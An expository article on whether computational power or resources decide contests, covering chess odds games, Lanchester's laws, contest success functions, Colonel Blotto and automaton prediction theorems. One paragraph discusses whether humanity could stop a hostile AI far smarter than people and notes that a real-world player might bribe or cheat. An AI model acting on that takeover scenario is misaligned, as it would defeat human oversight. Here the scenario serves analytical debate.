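# When computational power decides a contest and when resources do

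## What it means for resources or cleverness to decide a contest

In a contest, two or more parties want things they cannot all have, and what each one gets depends partly on what the others do. Chess matches, wars, elections and price wars between firms are all contests. In some contests the party that reasons better wins almost every time, as a grandmaster does against a beginner. In others the better reasoner gains little, because the outcome depends on who has more troops or money, or on facts that nobody can work out by thinking. Game theorists, military historians and computer scientists have studied what separates these two kinds of contest, and they share a few basic terms for explaining it.

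### Games, strategies and value

Game theorists call any interaction a game if the players' decisions, sometimes together with chance, determine what each player gets. They represent what a player gets from each outcome as a number, called a payoff. In a zero-sum game, two players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. (Chess is usually scored 1, ½ and 0, but the difference doesn't affect how either side should play.) A war usually isn't zero-sum, since both sides can end up worse off, though we can still treat the narrower question of who wins as zero-sum.

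*Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (Holzman, 2012) defines a strategy as a complete set of instructions that gives a move for every situation in which the player might have to choose one. A winning strategy beats every strategy the opponent could adopt, however clever. The value of a zero-sum game is the result when both sides play perfectly, or more exactly the number v such that one player can guarantee gaining at least v and the other can guarantee losing at most v. In games with chance or hidden moves, v is an average, and players may have to randomise to secure it.

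John von Neumann proved a theorem about games like chess, in which two players alternate, nothing is hidden and no dice are thrown. If the rules limit the length of play, either White has a winning strategy, or Black has one, or both can force at least a draw. The proof works backwards, labelling every finished position with its result, then every position one move earlier with the best result the player to move can reach, and so on to the start. This procedure also finds the perfect strategy, but for most real games it takes far too long to run. Jonathan Schaeffer's team needed 18 years of computing to show, in 2007, that draughts is a draw, and nobody knows the answer for chess. Holzman remarks that the theorem makes such games uninteresting, in principle, to players with unlimited computing ability, though they stay interesting to people. A good chess player beats a bad one only because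 at least one of them cannot do the whole calculation.

Computational power is how much a player can work out before acting, which depends on search, memory, speed and quality of judgement. Resources are what the player has to act with, such as pieces, troops, money, machines or time on the clock. Thinking faster adds to a player's computational power but doesn't give it more time to act, which is a resource. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay on the limits of intelligence, imagines a machine that thinks a hundred times faster than a person while playing StarCraft, a computer game in which players build armies in real time. The machine's factories still run at the same pace as everyone else's, so a thirty-second delay at the start could make it lose to a great human player.

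The remaining input is information, meaning facts that a player must observe because no amount of reasoning will produce them. Bridge players know the rules and the scoring but cannot see each other's cards. A general may not even know the equivalent of the rules, such as what losses the enemy would accept before giving up.

### Testing whether better thinking matters

We can test whether cleverness decides a contest by fixing the opponent and each side's starting resources, raising one side's computational power, and measuring how much its expected score changes. Let S(c, r) be a side's expected score when it has computational power c and starting resources r. The change is then S(c′, r) − S(c, r), where c′ is greater than c. Cleverness decides the contest if this change is large, and something else does if it is close to zero.

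The answer can change completely with r. The Intrinsic Perspective argues that people's impressions of how much intelligence matters come from situations in which everything else is equal. Chess with two full armies is one such situation. If a beginner became a master, their expected score against a club player would rise from near zero to near the maximum. If the same player had only a king, the improvement would gain them nothing, or at most a few more moves before the end. Whether chess is a game of skill therefore depends on what each side starts with.

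Benthall and Chuang (2018), in *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks*, built a game that isolates the effect of computational power. A random process produces a string of coin tosses of unpredictable length. Two players each submit a program that reads the string and guesses the number of heads. If both are right they split a prize, and if only one is right that player takes all of it. The players are identical except that one may use only programs that finish in a fixed number of steps, while the other's program may take time proportional to the length of the string. The second player counts the heads and is always right. The first can only guess, and loses the whole prize whenever the guess is wrong. Computational power matters in this game only until both players can count. After that they split every prize, and even a thousandfold increase in either player's computing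 power changes nothing.

### Four cases in which it hardly helps

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has the same kind of threshold, and an attentive child can reach it. Correct play is easy to learn, and even the most intelligent opponent can do no better than draw against it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the word "headroom" for the gap between how well people do a task and how well anyone could possibly do it. Noughts and crosses has no headroom because people can already play it perfectly. A task can also have little headroom because it is so hard that nobody, however intelligent, could do it well.

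A chess player who starts with only a king and eight pawns has 8 points of material against the opponent's 39, by the usual count in which a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9. The Intrinsic Perspective concludes that even someone out of practice would easily beat a superintelligence playing the weaker side. Nobody has proved this by exhaustive search, which in chess is feasible only when a handful of pieces remain, but no chess player would doubt it. Every move leads to a loss against a competent opponent, so a perfect player and a poor one get the same score. Such a contest is resource-limited, meaning that more computational power hardly changes who wins when resources are held fixed.

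A contest is information-limited when the missing input is facts that someone has to go and observe. If two people must guess which of two sealed boxes holds a coin, the cleverer one has no edge. A checkmate in five moves is different, because everything needed to find it is on the board and more search will find it. Much of medicine is information-limited, since nobody could cure cancer without running experiments. Weather forecasting is too, because small measurement errors grow until, after about ten days, Heninger and Johnson note, a simulation does worse than the historical average. A player can often get missing facts by spending resources on scouts, spies or laboratories, so a side that seems short of information may be short of the means to collect it, though a clever side will waste less on looking in the wrong places.

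Chance can outweigh skill even when both sides know everything that can be known. Suppose the better player wins 55% of the games in some dice game. That edge is barely visible in a single game, but over 101 games, if the rolls are independent, the better player comes out ahead about 84% of the time. So the number of repetitions matters as much as the game does, and a small advantage in judgement cannot accumulate in a contest that happens only once, as many wars do.

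### Perfect and fallible opponents

The value of a game describes play between perfect players. Real opponents make mistakes, so a player may save or even win a position that is lost in theory.

The chess ending of king and queen against king and rook shows how far the actual result can differ from the theoretical one. With a few exceptions, the side with the queen can force a win within 31 moves. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen against Belle, a chess computer with a complete table of the ending. The rules gave Browne 50 moves to win, and he failed. He prepared better for a rematch and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, according to the newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess*. Belle's position was theoretically lost both times, but it escaped once because it could find the most awkward defence on every move and a world-class human could not always find the reply. Errors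 can also decide a theoretically drawn position. Rook and bishop against a lone rook is generally a draw, but defending it is so hard that the grandmaster Keith Arkell reportedly won it 27 times out of 27.

The best move against a perfect opponent may also be a poor choice against a weak one. In rock, paper, scissors, the perfect strategy is to pick each option at random with equal probability. It breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. A player who notices that habit and plays paper wins every round.

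Top-level chess shows signs of something similar. In *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, Ismail (2022) used chess engines, programs that play far better than any person, to measure how much grandmasters lost by departing from the best moves. In elite games, Bobby Fischer lost the equivalent of 0.75 points per game and Magnus Carlsen 0.66, yet the two scored the same on a measure that combines mistakes with results. Ismail infers that Fischer's moves provoked more errors from his opponents. That is plausible, but the scores for these grandmasters are not adjusted for the strength of their opponents, so weaker opposition could produce the same pattern.

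A cleverer side can therefore do better than the value of the game if its opponent can make mistakes. How much better depends on how hard the opponent's task is.

### Does the richer side have a simple way to win?

A contest between a richer side and a cleverer one depends mainly on whether the richer side has a winning strategy simple enough for it to carry out. If it does, the other side's computational power is irrelevant, because a winning strategy beats every reply, even from an opponent with unlimited intelligence. If a winning strategy exists but is too hard for the richer side to find and follow, the cleverer side still has chances, as Belle did. When luck or hidden information rules out certainty, the same reasoning applies to a strategy that wins most of the time against any opponent.

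Maharajah and the Sepoys, an old Indian chess variant, has a very simple winning strategy for Black. Black has a full army, while White has only the maharajah, which moves like a queen or a knight and loses the game if checkmated. Against a careless opponent, the maharajah can attack two undefended pieces at once and capture the army piece by piece. But Black can memorise 22 moves that keep every piece protected and play them regardless of what White does. At move 23, Black chooses between two continuations depending on whether the maharajah is on one particular corner square, and gives checkmate by move 24 at the latest. A strategy in Holzman's sense could in principle need a separate instruction for every position on the board, but this one is short enough to fit on an index card.

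Few contests offer anything that tidy, but rough plans can be simple too. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing the engine Stockfish with its queen removed. The plan was to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. Equal exchanges increase the proportional lead of whoever is ahead. The human starts with 39 points of material to the engine's 30, or 30% more. After both sides have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, or 50% more, and the engine has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. An amateur can follow this plan, and titotal usually won.

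But how simple a plan is depends on the player who has to carry it out. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who was a strong player and had given up a queen, because titotal kept leaving pieces where they could be taken. Simplicity also depends on the opponent. According to a later comment on the forum copy of the essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, LeelaQueenOdds, an engine trained to exploit human errors, easily beats players of titotal's strength even without its queen. The extra queen is the same in both cases, but "avoid serious blunders" is much harder advice to follow against this engine.

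### Measuring the difference

Comparing results of this kind requires a scale for playing strength. The usual one is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Suppose A is rated 2000 and B 1600. The exponent is −400/400 = −1, ten to that power is 0.1, and E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games A should collect about 91 points, which might mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Players with equal ratings expect 0.5 each, and every further 400 points multiplies by ten the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker's.

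A rating gap lets us predict confidently who will win without predicting the moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains, using chess programs, that a weaker player cannot predict a stronger one's every move, or it would play just as well, but it can still be sure of losing. The rating formula has no term for resources because both sides begin a rated game with the same pieces. Chess players can make resources unequal with a handicap, also called odds, in which the stronger player gives up pieces before the game starts. The break-even handicap, at which two given players score equally, shows how much material offsets the difference in their strength.

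People argue about this largely because they disagree about whether humanity could stop a hostile AI that thought far better than people do. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and titotal answered that an amateur with an extra queen can win. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives the usual response, that a chess player in the real world can also bribe the opponent or switch the pieces while nobody is looking, so a plan that beats every reply on the board may still fail.

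## Mathematical models of contests: how much skill offsets a lack of resources

Chess players can find the handicap that makes a game even by playing more games. Nobody can replay a war with different armies, but a mathematical model lets us calculate an equivalent figure. The modeller writes down how numbers and skill produce the outcome, then solves for the skill that gives the smaller side an even chance. Depending on the model, a side outnumbered three to one may need to be three times as good or nine times as good, and in some games no amount of skill is enough.

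Lanchester's laws describe how fast two armies destroy each other. Contest success functions turn each side's effort into a chance of winning, and Colonel Blotto games model how each side divides a force among several places. In Lanchester's laws and contest success functions, skill is a number that measures how much each unit of resources achieves. The modeller has to supply that number, so we can't use these models to calculate how much extra computational power it would take to double it. In Colonel Blotto games, both sides' troops are equally good, and a player can show skill only in deciding where to send them.

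### Lanchester's laws of combat

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester, in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), contrasted fighting with swords and with rifles. Swordsmen in a line ordinarily fight one against one, however many comrades wait behind them. Riflemen can all fire at once, so each soldier in the smaller force comes under heavier fire than he can return.

Suppose B Blue soldiers and R Red soldiers fight with rifles. Each Blue puts β Reds out of action per minute, and each Red puts ρ Blues out of action. The numbers on each side then change at the rates

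dB/dt = −ρR and dR/dt = −βB.

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives βB dB = ρR dR. Integrating both sides gives

βB² − ρR² = constant.

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is its effectiveness per soldier times the square of its numbers. If Blue starts out stronger by this measure, it stays stronger, so it cannot run out of soldiers first and wins any fight to the finish. If Red has three times as many soldiers, Blue's soldiers must each be nine times as effective just to match it. Numbers are squared because an extra soldier adds to his side's fire and also gives the enemy one more target, whereas a better rifle only adds to the fire.

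Under the law, losses are very lopsided. If 1,000 soldiers fight 500 of equal quality until the smaller force is destroyed, the larger force loses only 134 and has √(1,000² − 500²) ≈ 866 left.

Swordsmen, by contrast, fight in pairs. If m pairs are fighting at any moment, Blue loses ρm soldiers per minute and Red loses βm, however many others are waiting to fight. Dividing one rate by the other gives the linear law, βB − ρR = constant. Under this law, a side outnumbered three to one needs soldiers only three times as effective to match its opponent.

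*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) explains that long-range weapons can also produce the linear law. When gunners shell an area without seeing their targets, their hits are proportional to both the number of guns and the number of enemies in the area. Both sides' loss rates then contain the product B × R, which cancels when we divide one rate by the other. A force under such fire can halve the enemy's effectiveness by spreading out over twice the area.

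The skill that a smaller force needs depends on whether the larger one can bring all its units into action against targets it can see. Preventing that can help the smaller force more than better weapons would. In an example from MacKay, Green has half as many units as Red, but each is three times as effective. Red's strength is 2² = 4 and Green's is 3 × 1² = 3, so Red wins if all the units fight at once. If Green can instead fight Red's army in two equal halves, one after the other, each half has a strength of only 1. Green's strength falls from 3 to 2 and then to 1, and it wins with √(1/3), or about 58%, of its units left.

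Fighting the enemy in N equal parts, one at a time, divides its total strength by N. With troops of equal quality, a general facing three times as many soldiers could therefore win by fighting them in ten equal groups, and would finish with about 32% of the original force. Planning would substitute for weapons nine times as good. The larger army may not let this happen, since its best plan is to stay together and engage with everything as fast as possible. That plan is about as easy to understand as exchanging pieces when ahead in chess, though terrain, supply lines or the need to guard several places may make it hard to carry out.

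MacKay also considers a small force of far better soldiers facing a crowd. At first the small force has targets everywhere, while most of the crowd can't get a clear shot. Suppose the small force is outnumbered ten to one but its soldiers are fifty times as effective. Under the square law it would lose, because 50 is less than 10². Under MacKay's equations for the early stage, only about 8% of the crowd remains by the time half of the small force has fallen. The small force would win easily even if the square law applied from that point on. So the square law can fail to apply for a while, even in open, aimed combat, if one force has a big enough lead in quality.

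All these equations predict the winner with certainty, which is unrealistic. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) treats casualties as random, so the weaker side sometimes wins. To win, it must first draw level at some point in the battle, and from there its chances are about even, so its probability of ever drawing level is roughly twice its probability of winning. Real battles fit either law rather poorly, as MacKay acknowledges, so the figures nine and three are best read as illustrations of how much the conditions of a fight can matter.

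### Contest success functions

Economists usually build chance in from the start. A contest success function gives each side's probability of winning from the effort both sides put in. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard form to study rent-seeking, in which firms or groups spend money competing for favours such as a licence or a subsidy. With skill included, it is

p = (ax)^r / ((ax)^r + (by)^r),

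where x and y are the two sides' resources, a and b are their skill, and r determines how sharply the larger effort wins. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls this exponent the "mass effect parameter". He leaves skill out of his formulas for simplicity but notes that adding it is straightforward. The result p can also stand for a share of the prize, as when two firms divide a market.

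If one side has a quarter of its rival's resources and double the skill, then x = 1, y = 4, a = 2 and b = 1. Its effective effort, ax, is 2, and its rival's, by, is 4. The first side's probability of winning is 41% if r = ½, 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3 if r = 1, 8/(8 + 64) = 1/9 if r = 3, and about one in a thousand if r = 10.

The odds of winning, p/(1 − p), are (ax/by)^r. A side with a quarter of the resources therefore needs four times the skill for an even chance, whatever r is. At any other skill level, its chances depend on r. If the side is well behind, a modest gain in skill improves its chances modestly when r is low and hardly at all when r is high. Close to parity, the same gain helps a great deal when r is high. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with r above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with r below 1 "poor-rewarding". With equal skill and a quarter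 of the resources, a side wins a third of the time at r = ½, a fifth of the time at r = 1 and one time in 65 at r = 3.

As r grows without limit, chance disappears and the side with the larger effective effort always wins. Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's equations are this limiting case. Repeating a contest also reduces the role of chance. For the dice player who wins 55% of games, playing 101 games instead of one helps about as much as multiplying r by eight. A side with less effective effort should therefore prefer a single chancy engagement to a long series.

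What "double the skill" means depends on the formula. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) uses ax^r in place of (ax)^r, so the exponent applies only to resources. In that version, a side with a third of the resources needs 3^r times the skill for an even chance, which is three times at r = 1 and nine times at r = 2, the same figures as Lanchester's linear and square laws. At r = 3, a side with a quarter of the resources and double the skill wins one time in 33, compared with one in nine under (ax)^r. The two formulas describe the same family of curves but measure skill in different units. Doubling skill is equivalent to doubling resources under (ax)^r, but under ax^r it only doubles the odds of winning, which is much less than doubling resources does when r is high.

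Hirshleifer also proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts:

p = 1/(1 + exp(k(y − x))).

Here k does the same job as r. The Elo formula is this curve with ratings in place of resources and k equal to about 0.0058. With k = 0.04, a side with 25 units against 100 wins about 5% of the time. If both sides have ten times as much, 250 against 1,000, its chance is practically zero, whereas Tullock's formula gives the same chance in both cases. So under the difference formula, a smaller side does worse as both sides grow in proportion. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits open battlefields where both sides are well informed and the weapons keep working, while the difference formula suits contests with places to hide, poor information and tired victors.

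Under the difference formula, a side that makes no effort also gets a share of the prize. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a prize is worth 400 to one player and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 units, and the second does best to commit nothing and keep the 6.7% share the formula gives it. The x and y in these formulas are the resources each side actually uses, and a rich side that doesn't value the prize enough may use very little of what it has.

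Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya review the theory behind contest success functions and find that Tullock's formula follows from several quite different kinds of assumption, such as models of random noise and lists of properties that a fair formula ought to have. This is a decent reason to trust the shape of the curve, but it doesn't tell us the value of r for a particular war or market, which determines whether the result is a third or a ninth.

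### Colonel Blotto

The French mathematician Émile Borel described the Colonel Blotto game in 1921. Two commanders each divide a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the other's choice. Whoever sends more troops to a field wins it, and each commander wants to win as many fields as possible. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the slow progress on the problem. Borel solved it for equal forces on three fields, and Gross and Wagner, who gave the colonel his name, solved it in 1950 for unequal forces on two. The case of unequal forces on three or more equally valuable fields remained unsolved until the economist Brian Roberson worked it out in 2006.

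Suppose the weaker side has X units, the stronger has Y, and they compete over n fields. If both sides play perfectly and X/Y is between 2/n and 1, the weaker side wins an average of X/(2Y) of the fields. With 50 units against 100 on ten fields, X/Y is 0.5, well inside the range of 0.2 to 1, so the weaker side wins a quarter of the fields on average, or 2.5.

We can check this figure by finding a plan that holds the weaker side to it. The stronger side groups the ten fields into five pairs. For each pair, it draws a random number between 0 and 20, sends that many units to one field and the rest of the 20 to the other. Each field is then equally likely to receive any amount from 0 to 20. Each unit the weaker side sends to a field raises its chance of winning there by 1/20, until 20 units make it certain. Fifty units therefore win at most 50/20 = 2.5 fields on average, however the weaker side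 places them.

The weaker side can also guarantee itself an average of 2.5 fields by leaving each field empty half of the time and otherwise sending a random amount between 0 and 20. It sends resources to five fields on average and wins about half of those.

The stronger side loses something if it is predictable. Suppose it sends ten units to every field and its opponent knows this. The weaker side needs slightly more than ten units to win a field, so its 50 units can win four fields but not five. Judging the opponent's plan correctly gains it 1.5 fields, but it still has no majority, and no other use of its 50 units would give it one.

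If the commander who takes most fields wins the war, the stronger side can win by splitting its units evenly. The even split beats every reply, and working it out only requires dividing by ten. It also removes the small risk in the random plan that the weaker side takes six fields by luck. The strategy stops working once the weaker side has more than 60 units, enough to put more than ten on each of six fields. Above that point the stronger side has to randomise, and how well each side thinks starts to matter. Perfect play also becomes hard to find. According to Paarporn and Marden, mathematicians have worked out formulas for games decided by a majority only when there are three fields.

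At the other extreme, a side with ten units or fewer wins nothing against the even split if ties go to the stronger side. With roughly 11 to 20 units, it wins a little. A formula from Roberson's *Errata* (2010), a correction to the 2006 paper, shows that 15 units win two thirds of a field on average. In *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025), Dziubiński studied the version in which units are indivisible and a tied field counts for neither side. In that version, the stronger side wins every field if its opponent has nine units or fewer. Dziubiński gives optimal strategies for many larger forces but no general solution for 11 to 17 units against 100, although a computer can solve any single case.

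The advantage can also switch sides when the goal changes. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who must hold every field against an attacker who needs only one, as when a company protects a computer network with many possible entry points. They use General Lotto, a variant in which each side has to stay within its budget only on average. This makes the mathematics much easier and hardly changes the results when there are ten fields or more and each side is scored by the number of fields it wins. In the defender's problem, having n fields has the same effect as multiplying the attacker's budget by n.

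A defender with 100 units against an attacker's 50 on ten fields in effect faces 500 units and holds out only 10% of the time. The defender would need 500 units for an even chance. The attacker has the easy job despite being poorer, because its best plan is to pick one field at random and send everything there.

### What information is worth

A commander in a Blotto game could use information about where the enemy has sent its troops and which fields are most valuable. Researchers have calculated how many troops each kind of information is worth.

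In *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024) studied a problem from the Dutch defence ministry in which a drone may spot enemy troops on their way to a battlefield. Blue has B units on average and Red has R. With probability u, Blue learns exactly how many units Red has sent before deciding whether to match them. If B/R is between u and 1, inclusive, Blue wins with probability (u + B/R)/2. Within that range, raising the chance of spotting Red by ten percentage points improves Blue's chance of winning as much as adding troops equal to 10% of Red's force.

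Suppose Blue has half of Red's resources. With no scouting, Blue wins 25% of the time. It wins 37.5% of the time if u is a quarter and 50% if u is a half. Better scouting doesn't help after that, because Red starts sending the same amount every time. Blue's scouts then have nothing to discover, and Blue has enough resources to match that amount only half of the time.

This ceiling applies to thinking as well as to scouting, because the arithmetic is the same whether Blue learns Red's numbers from a drone or works them out by reasoning. A player who could predict an opponent's every decision would be in the position of a Blue with u = 1, and with half the resources would still win only half of the time. Over ten fields that is five, one more than 50 units can take from an even split when ties go to the stronger side, because Brethouwer and colleagues award ties to Blue. Scouting has no such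 ceiling for a Blue with twice Red's resources, which wins 75% of the time with no scouts, 92% if u is a half and every time if u is 1.

Knowing which fields are valuable can help much more. In *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2019) gave this knowledge only to the weaker side. That side loses by less but still never comes out ahead when there are two fields, though it can win when there are three in the General Lotto version of the game.

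One three-field game has a main field and two minor ones, and only the weaker side knows which is which. In the extreme case, the minor fields are worth almost nothing. The stronger side has to spread its 100 units over all three fields, about 33 on each, while the weaker side sends all 50 of its units to the main field. The weaker side wins about two thirds of the total value, compared with a quarter if neither side knew. If the two sides had equal forces, either could give up as much as two thirds of its budget to learn which field was the main one and be no worse off.

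The advantage shrinks quickly as the minor fields become more valuable, because knowing where to concentrate helps little when every field is worth defending. With half its opponent's resources, the informed side comes out ahead only if each minor field is worth less than about 18% of the main one.

Paarporn and colleagues also prove a limit for ordinary Blotto games, in which neither side can ever exceed its budget. If the number of fields, n, is even, a side with less than 2/n of its opponent's resources cannot expect to win more than half of the total value, however much it knows about what the fields are worth. With ten fields, that threshold is a fifth. A stronger side with 100 units can hold its opponent to half the value with another simple plan, which is to put 20 units on each of the five fields that seem most valuable beforehand. An opponent with fewer than 20 units can't take any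 of them, and on average those five hold at least half of the value.

Whether computational power can supply this kind of knowledge depends on the contest. A campaign manager may be able to work out from published polls which districts will decide an election, but someone usually has to go and find out where an enemy keeps its ammunition.

### What the models leave out

These calculations hold the rules, weapons, participants and starting resources fixed. A cleverer side may gain more by changing one of these than by playing well within them. For a side with a quarter of its rival's resources and double the skill, moving the contest from r = 3 to r = 1 raises its chance of winning from 1/9 to 1/3. To have the same chance at r = 3, it would need 3.2 times its rival's skill. A force outnumbered three to one needs nine times its enemy's effectiveness, but only three times if it can make the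 enemy fight one to one. The richer side will try to change the conditions in its own favor, and the formulas don't cover which side gets to choose them.

New technology can change which mathematical law applies to a contest, as well as the numbers in that law. By Lanchester's reasoning, a force outnumbered three to one needed to be three times as effective per soldier to match its enemy with swords, but nine times as effective with rifles. A smaller side that invents a powerful weapon may therefore benefit at first but end up worse off than before if its larger enemy copies the weapon.

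Allies can matter even more. Lanchester imagines an army of 50,000 fighting two equally well-armed forces of 40,000 and 30,000. If it meets them separately, it can just match them, because 50² = 40² + 30². If they join up first, they are stronger by 70² to 50², or 49 to 25. The commander of the 40,000 can therefore nearly double his side's total strength by persuading the other force to join him in time, even if the soldiers fight no better. Some recent Blotto models, which Paarporn and Marden survey, include coalitions and decisions made in several stages, but the modeller still decides in advance which alliances are possible.

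The basic models also assume that resources don't grow. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes Lanchester's armies as isolated systems without reinforcements, and Blotto players get their whole budget at the start. At r = 3, the side with twice the skill and a quarter of the resources wins one contest in nine. If it could double its resources twice while its rival's stayed the same, the two sides would have equal resources and it would win eight in nine.

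## Theorems on players with unequal computing power

Lanchester's laws and contest success functions take skill as given. Game theorists and computer scientists have studied games in which the two sides differ only in how much they can remember or compute. Most of this work concerns one very simple game, in which a player with vastly more memory can predict a weaker one almost perfectly, unless the weaker player chooses its moves by tossing a coin.

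### Matching pennies played by automata

In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails, then reveal their choices. The matcher wins the round if the choices are the same, and the evader wins if they differ. A win counts 1 and a loss −1. Either player can break even on average by tossing a fair coin every round, whatever the other does, so the value of the game is zero. Neither player has troops or money that can run out, so a cleverer player can gain only by predicting its opponent's next choice.

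Theorists limit what a player can compute by modeling the player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies heads or tails, and the opponent's move determines the next state. For example, an evader might have two states, one for heads and one for tails, and keep its choice after a win but switch after a loss. A matcher that knows this can win every round by alternating heads and tails in step with the evader, which switches after each loss.

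An automaton with more states can follow a longer list of moves or react to more of the past. Theorists therefore use the number of states to measure a player's power. This measure covers memory, but not speed or the work of finding a good automaton. An automaton follows fixed rules once play begins, though a player may choose at random which automaton to use.

### How much memory a predictor needs

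Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how many more states than its opponent a player needs to gain an advantage. The players repeat a zero-sum game forever, and each receives its average payoff per round. If one player has n states and the other has n², n³ or any other polynomial in n, the repeated game's value approaches that of a single round as n grows. In matching pennies that value is zero, so the larger automaton gains nothing in the limit.

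Ben-Porath (1991) sets out the proof in a working paper of the same title. Before play begins, the weaker side defends itself by tossing a coin n times and building an automaton that repeats the resulting list of moves forever. To exploit the repetition, the stronger side has to carry what it has learned from one repetition to the next, and it can do so only through its state at the start of each repetition. Each possible starting state amounts to one fixed method of guessing the list, and a fixed method gets about half of a random list right.

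Suppose the weaker side has 1,000 states and the stronger side has a million. The probability that a given method guesses at least 600 of the 1,000 tosses is about 1.4 in ten billion. The probability that any of a million methods does that well is still less than one in 5,000. The stronger side therefore almost certainly predicts fewer than 60% of the moves, even though it has a thousand times as many states. Its number of states has to grow exponentially with the length of the list before one of its methods is likely to fit.

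Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found how many states an automaton needs to predict its opponent almost perfectly. In matching pennies, a matcher needs about 2^k states to predict an evader with k states, which is about 1.27 × 10^30 for k = 100. The matcher then does nearly as well as if it saw every move in advance, even if the evader chose its automaton at random. In rock, paper, scissors, which has three moves, the threshold is about 3^k.

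Prediction improves gradually as the number of states approaches 2^k. Neyman and Spencer show that a matcher with 1.999^k states already comes close to winning every round. A bound used in their proof also limits how well much smaller matchers can do. Recording 100 coin tosses takes 100 bits of memory, and an automaton with 2^50 states (about 10^15) can hold only 50 bits. It could record half of the tosses and guess the others, which would make it right 75% of the time. Cleverer coding could raise that, but to no more than about 89%. With 2^10 states (about a thousand), the bound is about 68%. These percentages are exact only in the limit, as k grows and the ratio of bits to k stays the same.

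Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, proved a stronger result for matching pennies, which the paper calls odds and evens. For every n, a single automaton beats all n-state automata, winning all but finitely many rounds against each. It has 2^n states multiplied by a polynomial in n, and no automaton with substantially fewer than 2^n states can do this. The weaker player can't avoid losing by choosing its automaton at random, because the same opponent beats every automaton it could choose.

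Makarov's proof improves on an older guess-and-check method from Ben-Porath. In Ben-Porath's method, the stronger side lists every automaton its opponent could be using, assumes it faces the first, and plays the perfect reply. If it loses a round, that guess was wrong, and it moves on to the next until it reaches one that never fails. For n = 100, this method needs about 10^434 states.

Makarov noticed that to keep winning, the stronger side only needs to know what its opponent does while losing. An n-state automaton that keeps losing must return to an earlier state within n rounds, and from then on it repeats itself. This leaves far fewer possibilities to try. There are about 10^24 different ten-state automata, but they can produce fewer than 20,000 losing patterns.

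Makarov's automaton arranges the losing patterns in a large ring and moves to the next one whenever it loses a round. The ring contains many copies of each pattern because the automaton doesn't track the opponent's current state and may try the right pattern at the wrong moment. Makarov proves that a suitable order exists without specifying it exactly. If the ring is ordered at random, the probabilities of failing against each possible opponent add up to less than 1, so at least one order must beat every opponent. For n = 100, the construction needs roughly 10^40 states.

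### From states to bits and rounds

The number of states is a misleading measure of how hard prediction is, because a memory of b bits has 2^b possible states. A predictor with 10^30 states, or about 2^100, needs only 100 bits of memory, which is 13 bytes. A short program that records its opponent's last 100 moves and expects them to recur in the same order has 2^100 states. It would run on any phone, and it beats every repeating list of 100 moves.

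The evader seems so much smaller because its list is built into its design, so it needs only about 7 bits of working memory to keep its place. The matcher has to learn the list during play and store it, which takes 100 bits.

Time is a more serious limitation. A long-run average ignores any finite number of losses, so these theorems set no limit on how long the stronger side can lose before it starts winning. Makarov's automaton could spend, say, 10^30 rounds on wrong guesses, which at a billion rounds per second would take more than 2,000 times the present age of the universe.

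A matcher with unlimited computing power can learn much faster. It considers every 100-state automaton that fits the play so far and bets on the move most of them would make next. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. There are about 10^432 candidates at the start, and halving that number 1,435 times leaves one, so the matcher can lose at most 1,435 rounds however long the game lasts.

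But some delay is unavoidable. If the evader repeats a list of 100 coin tosses, even a matcher that reasons perfectly can only break even on average over the first 100 rounds, because past tosses don't help it predict the next one. The contest is limited by information until the list repeats. The matcher should win about 150 of the first 200 rounds and 9,950 of the first 10,000. More generally, Neyman and Spencer report that unlimited computing power leads to near-perfect prediction if the game lasts much longer than k log k rounds, which is about 660 for k = 100. They cite a conjecture that the advantage disappears in much shorter games.

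The theorems support the conclusion that a sufficiently powerful player can exploit any opponent that follows fixed rules, provided they keep playing the same simple game for long enough. This is narrower than the claim that enough computing power always wins. Few wars or negotiations involve hundreds of identical rounds against an opponent that never changes its rules.

### Randomness as protection

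A player that tosses a fresh coin every round needs no memory, and no opponent can do better than break even against it on average. This simple strategy secures the value of the game, much as random splits do for the commanders in Colonel Blotto. But as in rock, paper, scissors, a player that chooses at random can't exploit its opponent's mistakes.

In most games the safe probabilities are harder to find than fifty-fifty. Benthall and Chuang describe a game that begins with a randomly drawn table of payoffs. The table may be very large, and it treats both players alike. One player has enough computing time to work out a safe mix of moves for any table. The other can't reliably find even a good reply to that mix. On average, the better-equipped player never loses on any table and gains on some, so it has an overall advantage. The proof doesn't show how large the advantage is, and it disappears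 once both players can do the calculation. Standard optimisation methods solve zero-sum games of this kind quickly unless the table is enormous.

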